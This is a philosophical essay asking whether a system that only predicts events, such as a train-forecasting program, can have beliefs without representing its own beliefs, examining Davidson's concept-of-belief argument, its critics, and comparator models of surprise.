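# Can a system that only predicts events have beliefs without representing its own beliefs?

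## Prediction, expectation, belief, and belief about belief

Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. A belief need not involve doubt or reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a creature needs in order to have beliefs. Some hold that nothing can have beliefs unless it can also think of them as beliefs, which may be true or false. Others think it is enough to expect something and to adjust when it fails to happen.

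A train due at a small station at 17:05 has not arrived by 17:06. Four systems could be said to have expected it. A departure board shows 17:05, which it copied from the timetable and will keep showing until the control office sends something different. A dog that comes to the platform every weekday to meet its owner trots to the spot where his carriage usually stops and watches the line. When no train comes, it whines, paces and goes back to watching. A passenger has read the timetable, told her sister that she will be home by six, and put her bag on her shoulder. A forecasting program has used the day's traffic and weather to calculate a probability of 0.93 that the train would arrive by 17:05. The program does nothing else, so it does not check whether the train came, and nothing in it changes if the train did not.

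English allows "expected" in all four cases, which is a reason to distinguish its senses. A prediction, as used here, is any state or output that specifies what will be observed or will happen, whether or not the system does anything with it. All four cases involve a prediction, but the predictions differ. The dog's presumably contains no clock time, only something like "his train, about now". The program's is a probability, and the empty track does not contradict it, since a good forecaster who gives 0.93 to each of a hundred trains should see about seven fail to arrive on time.

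An expectation is a prediction that a system holds and uses, for instance by preparing for the event or by comparing the prediction with what happens. The dog and the passenger have expectations, but the board and the program do not. The program is also a pure predictor, meaning that it issues predictions but has no goals and takes no actions of its own. This definition of expectation is deliberately undemanding. If the board had a track sensor and a rule that turned the display red when the sensor had detected nothing by 17:05, it would have an expectation, but we would not have to conclude that it believed anything. Psychologists often use the word differently. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an encyclopedia article for cognitive scientists, report that beliefs are called "expectations" and "credences" in cognitive psychology. That usage would settle the present question by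 definition.

A credence is a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so the program's 0.93 looks like one. But the standard way to determine a person's credence is by her bets. If she is 0.75 confident that a restaurant is open, she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. The program has nothing to stake and nothing it wants to win, so its number lacks the betting behaviour that usually gives such a number its meaning. Even a person may have a high credence in something without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lottery ticket holder who is 0.9999 confident of losing. Many find it natural to say that she still regards the matter as open.

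The passenger's belief that the train will arrive at 17:05 is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. If she believes that she believes this, or that her belief was false, she has a second-order belief, a belief about a belief. In *If You Believe You Believe, You Believe*, the philosopher Peter Baumann (2017) explains what it takes to ascribe a belief to oneself. She has to think of the believer as herself. If she sees a woman in a mirror at the end of the platform and thinks "that woman believes the train is coming", without recognising herself, she has ascribed a belief to herself only by accident. She also has to think of the state as a belief, which requires knowing at least that believing differs from, say, wanting. Unlike a belief that the train will come, a wish for it to come is not mistaken if it doesn't. Having the concept of belief means being able to think of a state as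 a belief, which may be true or false.

Metarepresentation is a wider notion. It means representing a representation as a representation, whether or not one has the full concept of belief. When the passenger thinks "the board is wrong", she metarepresents, because she treats the lit digits as being about the train and as inaccurate. Her thought is not about anyone's belief, including her own. A pigeon that sees the same digits as a patch of light also represents a representation, but it does not represent the digits as being about anything.

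With these terms, we can distinguish three thoughts that the empty track might prompt. "The train is not here" is about the track and requires only a look at it. "Things are not as predicted" is about the relation between an earlier prediction and the present scene. The board with the sensor computes this relation from a stored time and a reading. It uses the prediction as an input without representing it as a representation, let alone as a belief, and it could compare two temperatures in the same way. "I believed something false" requires the concepts of belief and falsity and the thought of oneself. A passenger who dozed off and woke at 17:10 might have only the first thought. Much of the argument about the dog is about which of these thoughts its pacing expresses.

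### Three accounts of belief

What makes a state a belief in the first place? The main answers in recent philosophy fall into three groups.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind and playing a certain role. The passenger must be able to use her representation of a train at 17:05 to infer other things, such as that she will be home by six, and to work out how to get what she wants. Jerry Fodor took such representations to be sentences in an inner language. Fred Dretske started from a simpler kind of representation, which a creature has if one of its parts has the function of being in a certain state only when something is so. Certain marine bacteria carry internal magnets that steer them downwards, away from oxygen-rich water, and on a view like Dretske's the magnets represent the direction of safety. He did not credit the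 bacteria with beliefs, because he thought beliefs required an integrated array of such representations, acquired partly by learning and poised to guide behaviour. He considered the question of exactly how rich the array must be largely one of terminology. The board stores "17:05", but it does not use it to infer anything and did not acquire it by learning.

For dispositionalists, a system's inner workings matter only as far as they produce the right pattern of dispositions. To believe that the train will arrive at 17:05 is to be disposed to say so when asked, to rely on it in making plans, to accept what follows from it, and to show surprise if it turns out false. Early versions counted only outward behaviour, but behaviour depends on what people want as well as on what they believe. A passenger who dreads going home may walk off to the café while fully believing that the train is about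 to arrive. Later, more liberal versions include other mental states in describing the dispositions and count private reactions, such as hidden surprise. The dog has a fair number of these dispositions, though not the one to say so. The program has almost none, and if it is run again on the same data, it produces the same number.

Interpretationists hold that a creature's beliefs are those that the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Daniel Dennett's test is whether treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reveals a pattern in its behaviour that we would miss if we relied only on physics or knowledge of its design. Saying of the dog "It thinks he's on this train" reveals such a pattern, because it explains the trotting, watching and pacing together. Attributing beliefs to the board reveals nothing more, since anyone who knows that it copies the timetable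 can already predict everything it will show. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would count as having beliefs. Donald Davidson sets a much stricter condition in *Rational Animals* (1982), where he reserves belief for creatures that communicate in language.

None of these accounts, as stated, mentions what a believer thinks about its own beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that most of them are compatible with belief in creatures that have no language. A philosopher who wants to include self-representation has to argue for it, and the natural place to start is the disposition to be surprised, which is part of the dispositionalist account. If being surprised already involves thinking that one was wrong, then that account implicitly requires self-representation.

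### The second-order requirement and the regress

The second-order requirement is the claim that nothing has beliefs unless it can represent its own beliefs. It has stronger and weaker versions, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

- The accompaniment claim: every belief is accompanied by a belief about it. If the passenger believes that the train will arrive, she also believes that she believes it.
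- The ability claim: every believer is able to form beliefs about its own beliefs, whether or not it forms one on a given occasion.
- The concept claim: every believer has the concept of belief.

The accompaniment claim implies the ability claim, since anyone who has beliefs about their own beliefs is able to have them. The ability claim implies the concept claim, if Baumann is right that nobody can ascribe a belief to themselves without the concept of belief. The converse implications do not hold. Baumann describes a man who laughs at the idea that his parents abandoned him when he was four, although therapy may uncover a repressed belief that they did. If there are repressed beliefs of this kind, the accompaniment claim is false, even though the man has the concept of belief and can report many of his other beliefs. A creature could also conceivably have the concept of belief but apply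 it only to others.

Davidson, the best-known defender of the requirement, argues for the concept claim, that a believer must have the concept of belief. He thinks having that concept involves having some beliefs about beliefs, but he rejects the accompaniment claim, that whoever believes something must also believe that she believes it.

He had good reason to avoid the stronger claim, which leads to a regress. Let B stand for "the passenger believes that" and p for "the train will arrive at 17:05". The accompaniment claim is that for any q, if Bq then BBq. So if Bp, then BBp. But BBp also reports a belief, whose content is Bp, so the claim applies again and yields BBBp, and so on without end. One belief about a train would then require infinitely many others, and after the first few it is hard to say what anyone would be thinking in having them. The problem is worse if the higher belief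 is what makes the lower state a belief. Then Bp requires BBp first, which requires BBBp first, and so on, so no belief can ever begin.

An infinite number of beliefs does not by itself refute the claim. People seem to believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, and so on for every larger number. The usual explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Dennett, is that one belief is explicit (there are eight planets) and the rest are implicit, meaning that the believer could quickly derive them. Higher-order beliefs are a poor parallel. "Fewer than 10" follows from "eight", but "I believe that the train will arrive" does not follow from "the train will arrive", which could be true in a world without believers. To get from one to the other, the passenger must be able to turn her attention from the train to her own opinion about it.

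Baumann distinguishes having a dormant belief from being disposed to form one. Someone who has never considered whether wild zebras wear raincoats will answer "no" at once. On Baumann's view, she may not have believed this beforehand, but only been disposed to form the belief. If the passenger's higher-order beliefs are like that, she does not have them yet but is able to form them, and the accompaniment claim amounts only to the ability claim.

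Eric Marcus nevertheless defends the strong version in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*. He argues that anyone who believes something can assert it honestly, and that anyone who can do that can say she believes it without looking for evidence about herself. Anyone who can say this, he argues, can act in light of the fact that she believes it, which amounts to knowing that she believes it. He answers the regress by arguing that believing and being aware of believing exercise a single capacity, so this knowledge is not a separate achievement. On his view, going on to say "I know that I know that I believe" adds no meaning.

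The reply has some logical support. Baumann rejects the accompaniment claim but argues for its converse, that whoever believes that she believes something does believe it. If both claims were necessarily true, Bp and BBp would be true in exactly the same circumstances. A coarse-grained theory of content counts beliefs as the same when they are true in the same circumstances, so on that theory the infinite series would collapse into two beliefs. But the theory also has the hard-to-accept consequence that believing that 1 + 1 = 2 is the same as believing that the cosine of 0 is 1.

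Marcus's defence does not settle whether the dog on the platform has beliefs. He discusses only the state that normal adult humans are in when they believe something, a state for which it makes sense to ask someone her reasons. He grants that animals have thoughts about the world but denies that those thoughts take the same form as ours. Perhaps nobody can be in the adult state without knowing it, but it would not follow that the dog has no state that deserves to be called belief.

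Sydney Shoemaker's *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012) defends the weaker view that only "available" beliefs, which the subject is ready to assent to, reason from and act on, bring higher-order beliefs with them. The series of higher-order beliefs can therefore stop at the first one that is not available. This view also does not imply that belief as such requires belief about belief.

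The ability claim and the concept claim are therefore the versions to take seriously. Neither requires anything infinite, and a passenger who can think "I was wrong about the train" meets the requirements of both. The dog very probably does not. A two-year-old child may not either, if the developmental psychologists who find no grasp of false belief before the age of three are right, though others think they find it earlier.

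### Two questions

Whether belief requires representing one's own beliefs is a separate question from whether prediction is enough for belief, though the two are easily confused. The dog is a test case for the first question because it predicts, prepares and reacts, as far as anyone can tell, without thinking about its own beliefs. The program only predicts, so it is a test case for the second.

If self-representation is necessary for belief, prediction is not sufficient, because the board predicts without representing any belief of its own. If prediction is sufficient, the board believes that the train will come at 17:05, and self-representation is not necessary. Answering no to either question leaves the other open. Davidson holds that self-representation is necessary, which commits him to denying that prediction is sufficient. Norman Malcolm, whose view Davidson discusses, was willing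 to say that a dog believes the cat went up the oak tree. The only thing he reserved for language users was the further awareness of being aware of it. He therefore denies that self-representation is necessary, but this leaves open what he should say about a forecasting program. Dretske's treatment of the bacteria amounts to denying both claims. His conditions for belief include learning and the guidance of behaviour but no thoughts about one's own beliefs, and a bare indicator does not meet them.

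Even if the dog has a belief about the train, it does not follow that the program has one. The dog's prediction is connected to its wanting its owner, its walking to the right end of the platform, and what it does when he fails to appear. The program's output of 0.93 has no such connections. Whether belief requires any of them is a separate question from whether the dog must be able to think about its own mind to have a belief.

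## Davidson's argument that a believer must have the concept of belief

Donald Davidson argues that only creatures with language can think. One step in his argument is the claim that a believer must have the concept of belief, which one can accept while doubting his further claims about language. He first argued for it at the end of *Thought and Talk* (1975), and he gave his fullest statement of the argument in *Rational Animals* (1982). He returned to the subject in lectures at Leuven in 1994, the first of which opens his collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

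The argument concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting, hoping and fearing whose content a whole sentence could express. It has four premises:

1. Whatever has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Whatever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Whatever can be surprised has the concept of belief.
4. Whatever has the concept of belief has language.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 together imply that anything with propositional attitudes has language. The premise about surprise is meant to support the claim that a believer must have the concept of belief.

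Few people dispute that other attitudes require beliefs. Someone who is glad that a gun is loaded must believe that it is loaded. Someone who only wonders whether it is loaded still needs other beliefs, for instance that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable object. Davidson gives no fixed list of the beliefs required, but he thinks there must be a great many, because a thought's place among other thoughts determines which thought it is.

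He uses this point to question Norman Malcolm's story about the dog and the cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve and barks at the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the one the cat climbed last time. Does the dog believe that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, or that it is in the tree it climbed last time? For a person these are different beliefs, since she may hold one without the other, and we can usually tell from what she says which she holds. Davidson cannot see how to make sense of the difference for the dog. He also doubts that the dog can think of the thing as a tree at all unless it believes that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn.

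These doubts are mainly about how finely we can describe a dog's thoughts. Davidson says they suggest that there can hardly be thought without language, but they don't show that thought requires language. To show that, he needs the claim that a believer must have the concept of belief. He puts the word "argument" in quotation marks when he introduces this claim, and warns that a reader could challenge his reasoning at several points.

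### The coin in the pocket

Davidson imagines that he believes there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. He argues that he could not have been surprised without already having beliefs, though he could have been frightened. He adds, a little more tentatively, that anyone with a belief like this one can be surprised, because something might happen that would change their mind.

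But surprise requires more than a change of belief. When Davidson turns out his pocket and stops believing the coin is there, he is surprised only if he is also aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now. That awareness is a belief about a belief, since he now thinks, among other things, that his earlier belief was false.

Davidson is inclined to think that every case of surprise involves thinking that an earlier belief was false, but he does not insist on it. He does claim that having any belief requires a large stock of beliefs, and that nobody can have such a stock without being open to some surprises of this kind, which involve beliefs about whether one's own beliefs are correct. He concludes that surprise about some things is a necessary and sufficient condition of thought in general.

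Three conditionals are at work here:

- If a creature can be surprised, it has beliefs.
- If a creature can be surprised, it has the concept of belief.
- If a creature has beliefs, it can be surprised.

The claim that a believer must have the concept of belief follows if every believer can be surprised and anything that can be surprised has that concept. Surprise presupposes a belief, but this doesn't support the premise that every believer can be surprised. Similarly, someone who regrets buying a ticket must have bought one, but it doesn't follow that everyone who buys a ticket is capable of regret.

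So the argument depends on whether a believer must be capable of surprise. Davidson thinks it must be, because something could always happen to change the belief about the coin. But he has just distinguished changing a belief from being surprised, and only surprise involves the concept of belief. His reason supports only the weaker conclusion that a believer must be capable of changing its beliefs.

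An animal might expect food in a box, find none, stop expecting food there and try the next box, without ever comparing its present view of the box with its former one. Davidson has to say that this animal never believed there was food in the box. He may be right, but that is the point in dispute, and his coin example can't settle it, because the man in it is an adult who obviously has both the belief and the concept of belief. Nor does it help that the man has many beliefs. Beliefs about coins, pockets and trousers are all beliefs about the world, and it isn't clear why having more of them should mean also having a belief about a belief.

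Davidson also discusses a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, lives alone on Earth and has no language. People watch him through a one-way mirror. He finds a shiny metal, heats it and tries to hammer it into shape, but it is no softer than when it was cold. He tries again, more slowly, and fails again. He paces, then sits still for fifteen minutes, staring ahead. Then he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, and this time the metal gives way. Weiss thinks this behavior would be firm evidence that Arthur had reflected on his beliefs. Davidson sets aside Weiss's vocabulary but agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts and, of course, beliefs.

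This is a large concession from someone who thinks that reflective thought requires language. To keep the language premise, Davidson must deny that Arthur is surprised. He cannot deny that Arthur paces and stares, so he must be using "surprise" to mean the thought that one was wrong, rather than anything a creature does when events go against its expectations.

Surprise could be the thought that one's earlier belief was false. That thought certainly requires the concept of belief, but we have no reason yet to think that every believer is capable of it. Surprise could also be a reaction, such as an infant's longer look at an impossible event. It is much more plausible that believers are generally capable of such a reaction, but doubtful that it requires the concept. Davidson's argument needs one kind of surprise that every believer is capable of and that requires the concept of belief, and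 he does not show that there is one.

In the Leuven lecture, Davidson gives surprise a smaller role. A man who believes there is a dragon in the closet opens the door, sees no dragon and is surprised. Davidson now says that surprise cannot explain how we come to have the idea of a truth independent of us, because nobody can be surprised without already having that idea. He says the same of expectation, because to expect something, as he uses the word, is to admit that the expectation may fail. This requires much more than preparing for an event and checking whether it comes. On this account, surprise is at most a sign that a creature has the concept of belief, so Davidson needs a different reason why a believer must have that concept.

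### Being wrong by one's own lights

Davidson finds that reason in the possibility of error. Beliefs can be true or false, and he thinks this is the most important thing about the concept of belief. To have that concept is therefore to have the concept of objective truth, the idea that how things are does not depend on how one takes them to be. This gives a parallel version of the argument:

1. Whatever has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
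2. Whatever has beliefs has the concept of objective truth.
3. Whatever has the concept of objective truth has language.

In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson links belief to objective truth by arguing that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken, and that this understanding requires grasping the contrast between true and false belief.

An obvious objection is that a state can be false even if its owner doesn't understand that it can be false. A station's departure board can show the wrong time for a train, and nobody thinks the board has a concept of error. Davidson has a good answer. The board is wrong by our standards, because we put it there to tell us about trains. In the Leuven lecture, he imagines a robot designed to survive in hostile country, with sensors, defences and the ability to learn. The robot can also make mistakes, but he counts them as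 mistakes only from the point of view of the people who built it for a purpose.

Davidson does not think a creature has concepts just because nobody designed it. He denies that an earthworm that eats poison has mistaken it for food, since the poison was just the stimulus that caused it to eat. A hummingbird survives because evolution has programmed it to feed on flowers of certain colours, and we can describe this without supposing that it classifies anything as a flower. A creature might even construct a map of its surroundings without having the idea that it was a map of anything. Davidson uses the word "concept" only for creatures that can make a mistake from their own point of view as well as an observer's.

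I think this is the best case for the concept claim. (One can put it without mentioning surprise at all.)

To believe something is to be answerable to how things are, and a creature that merely passes from one state to another as its stimulation changes isn't answerable to anything. For a state to be the creature's own view, the creature must hold itself to a standard of correctness. Davidson takes this to require recognising that its view could be wrong.

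For the same reason, Davidson doesn't think animals must have beliefs and desires just because we can successfully explain their behaviour that way. He admits that the method works and that we often have no better one. But someone who knew nothing about missiles might have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's movements than to suppose that it wanted to destroy the aircraft and believed it could do so by moving as it does. This observer would be justified in supposing so, but wrong. Davidson grants that animals behave far more like us than missiles do, but he argues that we can usefully explain a creature's behaviour while crediting it with more structure than that behaviour calls for.

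Critics have replied that a creature can recognise a mistake without having the concept of a mistake. Hans-Johann Glock and Dave Beisecker both argue along these lines, and Beisecker looks for the creature's own standard in its expectations and in what it does when they fail. People, too, can keep to a standard without having a concept of it. A three-year-old who says "I goed", stops and says "I went" has corrected herself by her own standard, though she has no concept of the past tense. Davidson could answer that she is merely settling into a habit, but then he would have to explain how correction differs from a change of habit, without simply assuming that the difference lies in having the concept.

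Davidson's examples leave a gap between the earthworm, which does nothing about its error, and the passenger who thinks "I was wrong about the train", who conceives of hers as an error. The dog on the platform falls between them. The empty track matters to the dog because it wants its owner, and it keeps searching. If a state can be wrong for a creature because of what the creature wants and does, the earthworm and the passenger are not the only possibilities, and Davidson gives no argument that they are.

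Another objection, from Adina Roskies (2015) in *Davidson on Believers*, is that one must be able to believe things before one can believe anything about one's beliefs. Davidson would reject this ordering. He holds that making judgments, having concepts and having the idea of truth each require the others. This is consistent, but then it is hard to understand how a child learns the concept of belief, because until she has it she has no beliefs to learn it from. Her first belief and her first grasp of the concept would have to arrive together. Davidson softens this by allowing a continuum of cases and seeing little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. But if a child can have something like beliefs while she has only something like the concept, the dog may have something like beliefs too.

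Davidson also argues that having the concept of belief requires language. He thinks we get the idea of error from interpreting other people, when we find that a speaker holds a false sentence true. He compares this to surveying. Someone fixed to one spot can tell an object's direction but not its distance, and two creatures that respond to the same object and to each other have the second viewpoint that one creature lacks. He admits that he does not know how to show that this is the only route to the idea of objective truth. Roskies objects that nothing in the comparison requires speech rather than some other joint activity, and that a creature must already take the other to be part of an external world before using it as a second viewpoint. Robert Lurz, in the dissertation *Animal Minds* (1998), describes a case in which, he argues, a creature without language would show that it had beliefs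 about beliefs.

### What counts as having the concept

Roskies distinguishes three meanings of "the concept of belief", a phrase used so far as if it had only one, and argues that Davidson's premises are all true only if the meaning changes from one premise to another.

On the robust reading, a creature has the concept of belief only if it can attribute a mistaken view of the world to others and recognise the circumstances that lead to such a view. Psychologists test for this with false-belief tasks. In a typical version, a child watches a puppet put a marble in a basket and leave. While the puppet is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks where the puppet will look for it. A child who understands that the puppet has a false belief will choose the basket. Many studies have found that children don't reliably do so until about age four.

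If those studies measure the concept correctly, the concept claim implies that a typical three-year-old has no beliefs. That is very hard to accept, because children of two and three talk about the things around them, say what they want, and make remarks such as "I think the ball is under the bed". Roskies concludes that, on this reading, belief does not require the concept of belief.

Other psychologists think the standard task underestimates young children, because it requires good language skills and the ability to suppress an obvious answer. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used looking times instead and reported in 2005 that fifteen-month-old infants seemed to expect an actor to search for a toy where she falsely believed it was. If that is right, children have the concept of belief before they have much language, and the premise that the concept requires language is false. Roskies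 therefore argues that either reading of the evidence refutes one of Davidson's premises.

Her dilemma works against Davidson's conclusion about language, but it counts against the concept claim only if children first pass false-belief tests at a late age. If infants already understand false belief, they may have beliefs and the concept together, and the claim survives. Other laboratories have failed in several attempts to repeat infant results of this kind, and psychologists still disagree about what infants grasp. If the early results do not hold up, the evidence counts against the concept claim on the robust reading, because three-year-olds talk readily but fail the test.

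A defender can still say that a child who fails the task may have the concept of belief, because she may understand that people can be wrong but be unable to keep track of who saw what. This is reasonable, but it gives up the robust reading, which makes passing the task the criterion for having the concept. Davidson has little reason to object to giving up that reading, since Roskies finds no evidence in Davidson's texts that he meant anything so demanding.

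On the deflationary reading, having the concept of belief requires only understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. This fits what Davidson says about objective truth. It also makes the concept claim more plausible, since a believer then needs little more than some sense that it can be wrong about the world. But Roskies argues that infants and animals meet this condition. An infant who expects two toys behind a screen looks for longer when the screen comes down and reveals only one. On her account, the infant has compared an inner image with the scene and given precedence to the scene, which is essentially what it takes to recognise that belief and reality can differ. If she is right, the concept does not require language.

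Roskies sets the standard for a concept of reality too low here. If such a comparison were enough, the departure board with a track sensor would have the concept. An infant may well do more than the board, but its longer look doesn't establish what more it does. Davidson can fairly reply that the infant's behaviour expresses, at most, "things are not as predicted", whereas his argument requires the thought "I believed something false".

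This reply doesn't save the claim that a believer must have the concept of belief. If making the comparison is enough for having the concept, the claim may be true, but it is so weak that a creature could satisfy it without representing any belief as a belief. If having the concept takes more than that, Davidson has to explain why belief needs the richer thought, and we have seen no explanation in the coin and earthworm examples.

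On an intermediate reading, having the concept means being able to attribute representational states to oneself or others, whether or not one can pass a false-belief test. Applied to oneself, this means that a believer must be able to think of herself as a believer. Roskies finds arguments that this ability matters for a rich kind of rationality, but none that it is part of having beliefs.

The requirement to have the concept of belief can also be weaker or stronger when the concept is applied to others. Subordinate primates will approach food near a dominant male when he cannot see it and keep away when he can. If keeping track of what another animal sees is enough, the concept does not require language. If the creature must attribute beliefs as such, perhaps language is necessary, and Roskies sees no compelling evidence that other animals attribute beliefs in this way. But she finds no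 positive argument in Davidson that a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others in order to have beliefs itself.

This is why she charges Davidson with equivocation. "Belief requires the concept of belief" is plausible if having the concept just means sensing that the world may not be as one takes it to be, while "the concept of belief requires language" is plausible if it means being able to attribute beliefs as such. If the argument uses the concept in a different sense in each premise, the premises don't support the conclusion, though it might still be true.

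### Believing that a sentence is true

R. G. Frey reached a similar conclusion about animals with a shorter argument. In *Interests and Rights* (1980), he considers a book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible. Frey argues that the collector wants one only because he believes his collection lacks one, and that to believe this is to believe that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. On his view, an animal without language cannot believe that a sentence is true, so it has no beliefs of this kind and therefore no desires. Frey concludes that such an animal also lacks interests in the sense that matters for moral rights, because he thinks those interests depend on desires. He doesn't think needs are enough, since a tractor needs oil in much the same way that a dog needs water.

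On Frey's account, every belief involves metarepresentation, because taking a sentence to be true means treating it as a representation and judging it correct. This claim is stronger than Davidson's, and it leads to a regress like the one facing the accompaniment claim. The belief that a sentence is true is itself a belief, so it must consist in believing that a further sentence is true, and so on. Frey could stop the regress by allowing that some beliefs are not about sentences, but then he would need another reason to deny those beliefs to dogs.

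In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson considers a simpler argument that only speakers have beliefs, but does not adopt it. On this argument, to attribute a belief to Jones is to say which sentence he would honestly utter, so a creature that cannot speak has no beliefs. Davidson says we need not accept this proposal. When he says that Jones believes that snow is white, he means to describe Jones's state of mind, and as far as that analysis goes, a creature without language could be in the same state.

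Tom Regan replied to Frey in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that an English speaker and a German speaker can share a belief although they accept different sentences, so what they believe is not a sentence. Regan also asks how a child could learn to talk if she had no beliefs beforehand. When her father holds up a ball and says "ball", she has to connect the word with the thing he is showing her, and Regan thinks she cannot do this without already believing something about it. Frey might answer that at first the child is only trained to make the right sounds. He would then have to explain how this training turns into understanding without any belief.

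Regan's reply does not require the child to have any view about her own beliefs. The child needs to take the ball to be what her father means, but she may be unable to think of this as an opinion that could be false. Even if Davidson were right about animal belief, Frey's moral conclusion would not follow. In a footnote to *Rational Animals*, Davidson says he sees no reason to treat creatures without thought or language less kindly than those that have them, and that if anything the opposite is true.

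## What it takes to be surprised

Davidson holds that being surprised means thinking that something one believed was false. Psychologists who study surprise usually start instead from a mechanism that compares a prediction with an observation and reacts when the two differ. This mechanism matters to Davidson's argument because it might explain how surprised creatures behave without assuming that they have any thoughts about their own beliefs.

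### A comparator on the platform

Suppose an engineer connects the station's forecasting program to a track sensor and gives it a rule for learning. It then works as follows:

1. It stores a prediction, p = 0.9, that the train will arrive by 17:05.
2. At 17:05 it receives an observation, o, which is 1 if the sensor has detected a train and 0 if it hasn't. Today o = 0.
3. It compares the two by subtracting: o − p = 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.
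4. It passes this number, the prediction error, to its other parts.
5. If the error is greater than 0.5 in either direction, it suspends its other work and reads the sensor every second instead of every minute.
6. It adjusts its estimate for tomorrow by adding a fraction of the error. This fraction is the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.81.

If the train had come, the error would have been only +0.1, the program would have continued its other work, and the estimate would have risen to 0.91. If the train doesn't come tomorrow either, the error will be −0.81 and the estimate will fall to about 0.73.

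The program now has an expectation, since it uses its prediction. But nothing in the first three steps represents the prediction as a belief, because the stored 0.9 is about the train and the sensor's 0 is about the track. Like the departure board with a track sensor, the program only uses its prediction as an input.

The error signal is a harder case because it carries information about the prediction. Anyone who knows how the program works can tell from an error of −0.9 that the program had given the train a probability of 0.9. But no step in the program infers the prediction from the error. The remaining steps depend only on the error's size and sign. A large error triggers extra sensor readings, and a negative one lowers the estimate.

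The program always corrects its prediction to fit the observation, never the other way round, but this doesn't show that it treats the prediction as fallible. It does show a real difference between a prediction and a target. A thermostat also compares two numbers, the room's temperature and a target, but it uses the difference to change the room, not the target. The engineer can produce this contrast just by deciding what the error signal will change, without giving the program the idea that predictions can be false.

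As with the earlier forecast of 0.93, one missing train doesn't show that the program made a mistake. If the other nine in ten trains arrive, their errors of +0.1 cancel today's −0.9. A passenger who judges that she was wrong about the train may then ask whether she misjudged the odds or was unlucky, but the program's error signal is the same in both cases.

A system can therefore compare a representation with what happens and signal a mismatch without being able to judge that it was mistaken. Davidson's inference from surprise to the concept of belief requires that judgment.

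### How surprising is an empty track?

Information theory measures how unexpected an outcome is by its surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the system assigned to it. The program assigned a probability of 0.1 to the train not arriving, so the surprisal when it didn't arrive was −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. If the train had arrived, the surprisal would have been −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits.

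Surprisal is a poor guide to how surprised a person will be. Suppose a train is equally likely to arrive at any of ten platforms, and it arrives at platform 4. Its arrival there had a probability of 0.1 and a surprisal of 3.32 bits, but no one on the platform will be astonished.

*The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviews formulas that psychologists have tested against people's ratings of their own surprise. The simplest equates surprise at an outcome A with its improbability, 1 − P(A). This fits the ratings well when people think of only two possible outcomes, such as winning or losing a lottery. When there are more, surprise seems to depend on how much more likely another outcome was than A. A contrast formula captures this by setting surprise at log₂(1 + P(M) − P(A)), where M is the most likely outcome, and it fits the ratings reasonably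 well in several such cases.

| What happens | Surprisal | Improbability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train, rated at 0.9, arrives | 0.15 bits | 0.10 | 0 |
| The train, rated at 0.9, does not arrive | 3.32 bits | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The train comes in at one of ten equally likely platforms | 3.32 bits | 0.90 | 0 |

These are only a few of the proposals. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, 2022) identifies 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, sorts them by how they depend on an agent's belief, and finds no consensus on which is right. "Belief" in such models typically means a probability distribution, so the program with the sensor has beliefs by that definition. The formulas in the table require the probabilities that a system assigns to events, but not beliefs about those probabilities.

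They also fit psychological evidence. In a quiz experiment that Reisenzein and colleagues report, people rated how certain they were of their answers and then how surprised they were by the solutions. For the average participant, the correlation between surprise and unexpectedness was 0.78. We should expect this if surprise depends on a comparator, but someone who always thought "I was wrong" when a confident answer failed would give much the same ratings.

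### A signal about one's own beliefs

The program's comparator handles a single number. Reisenzein (2009), in *Emotions as metarepresentational states of mind*, describes one that compares whole beliefs. He assumes that people think in an inner language and that each sentence in it has one tag for how strongly they believe it and another for how strongly they want it to be true. In his example, Mary wants a politician called Schroiber to become chancellor but is fairly sure he will lose. Her sentence "Schroiber wins the election" has a belief tag of 0.05 and a desire tag of 50 on a scale from −100 to 100.

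When Mary hears on the news that Schroiber has won, the same sentence enters a separate store for new beliefs with a belief tag of 1. A comparator checks it against her existing beliefs and outputs an unexpectedness signal of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Another comparator checks it against her desires and outputs 1 × 50 = 50, so her surprise is pleasant.

The signal turns Mary's attention to the victory and makes her mind stop treating the old belief as true, although she can still remember its content. If the signal is strong enough, she also feels surprised. Her belief changes automatically, so she does not first have to judge that her old belief was false.

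Reisenzein calls surprise a nonconceptual metarepresentation. He likens the comparator to a sense organ that detects the state of a person's beliefs and desires instead of the world. Its signal carries information about that state but has only a quality and an intensity, with no sentence-like internal structure.

If Reisenzein is right, Mary's surprise is in some sense about her beliefs, even if she is thinking only of the election, and Davidson could welcome that. But she can have the signal without the concept of belief, just as she can feel hot without the concept of temperature. The signal can also carry information about a belief without representing it as a belief. The program's error signal carries information about its prediction, so if that were enough for metarepresentation, the program would metarepresent too. In the stricter sense used so far, neither signal is a metarepresentation,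 because a bare intensity of 0.95 does not indicate which belief failed, that it was a belief, or that it was false.

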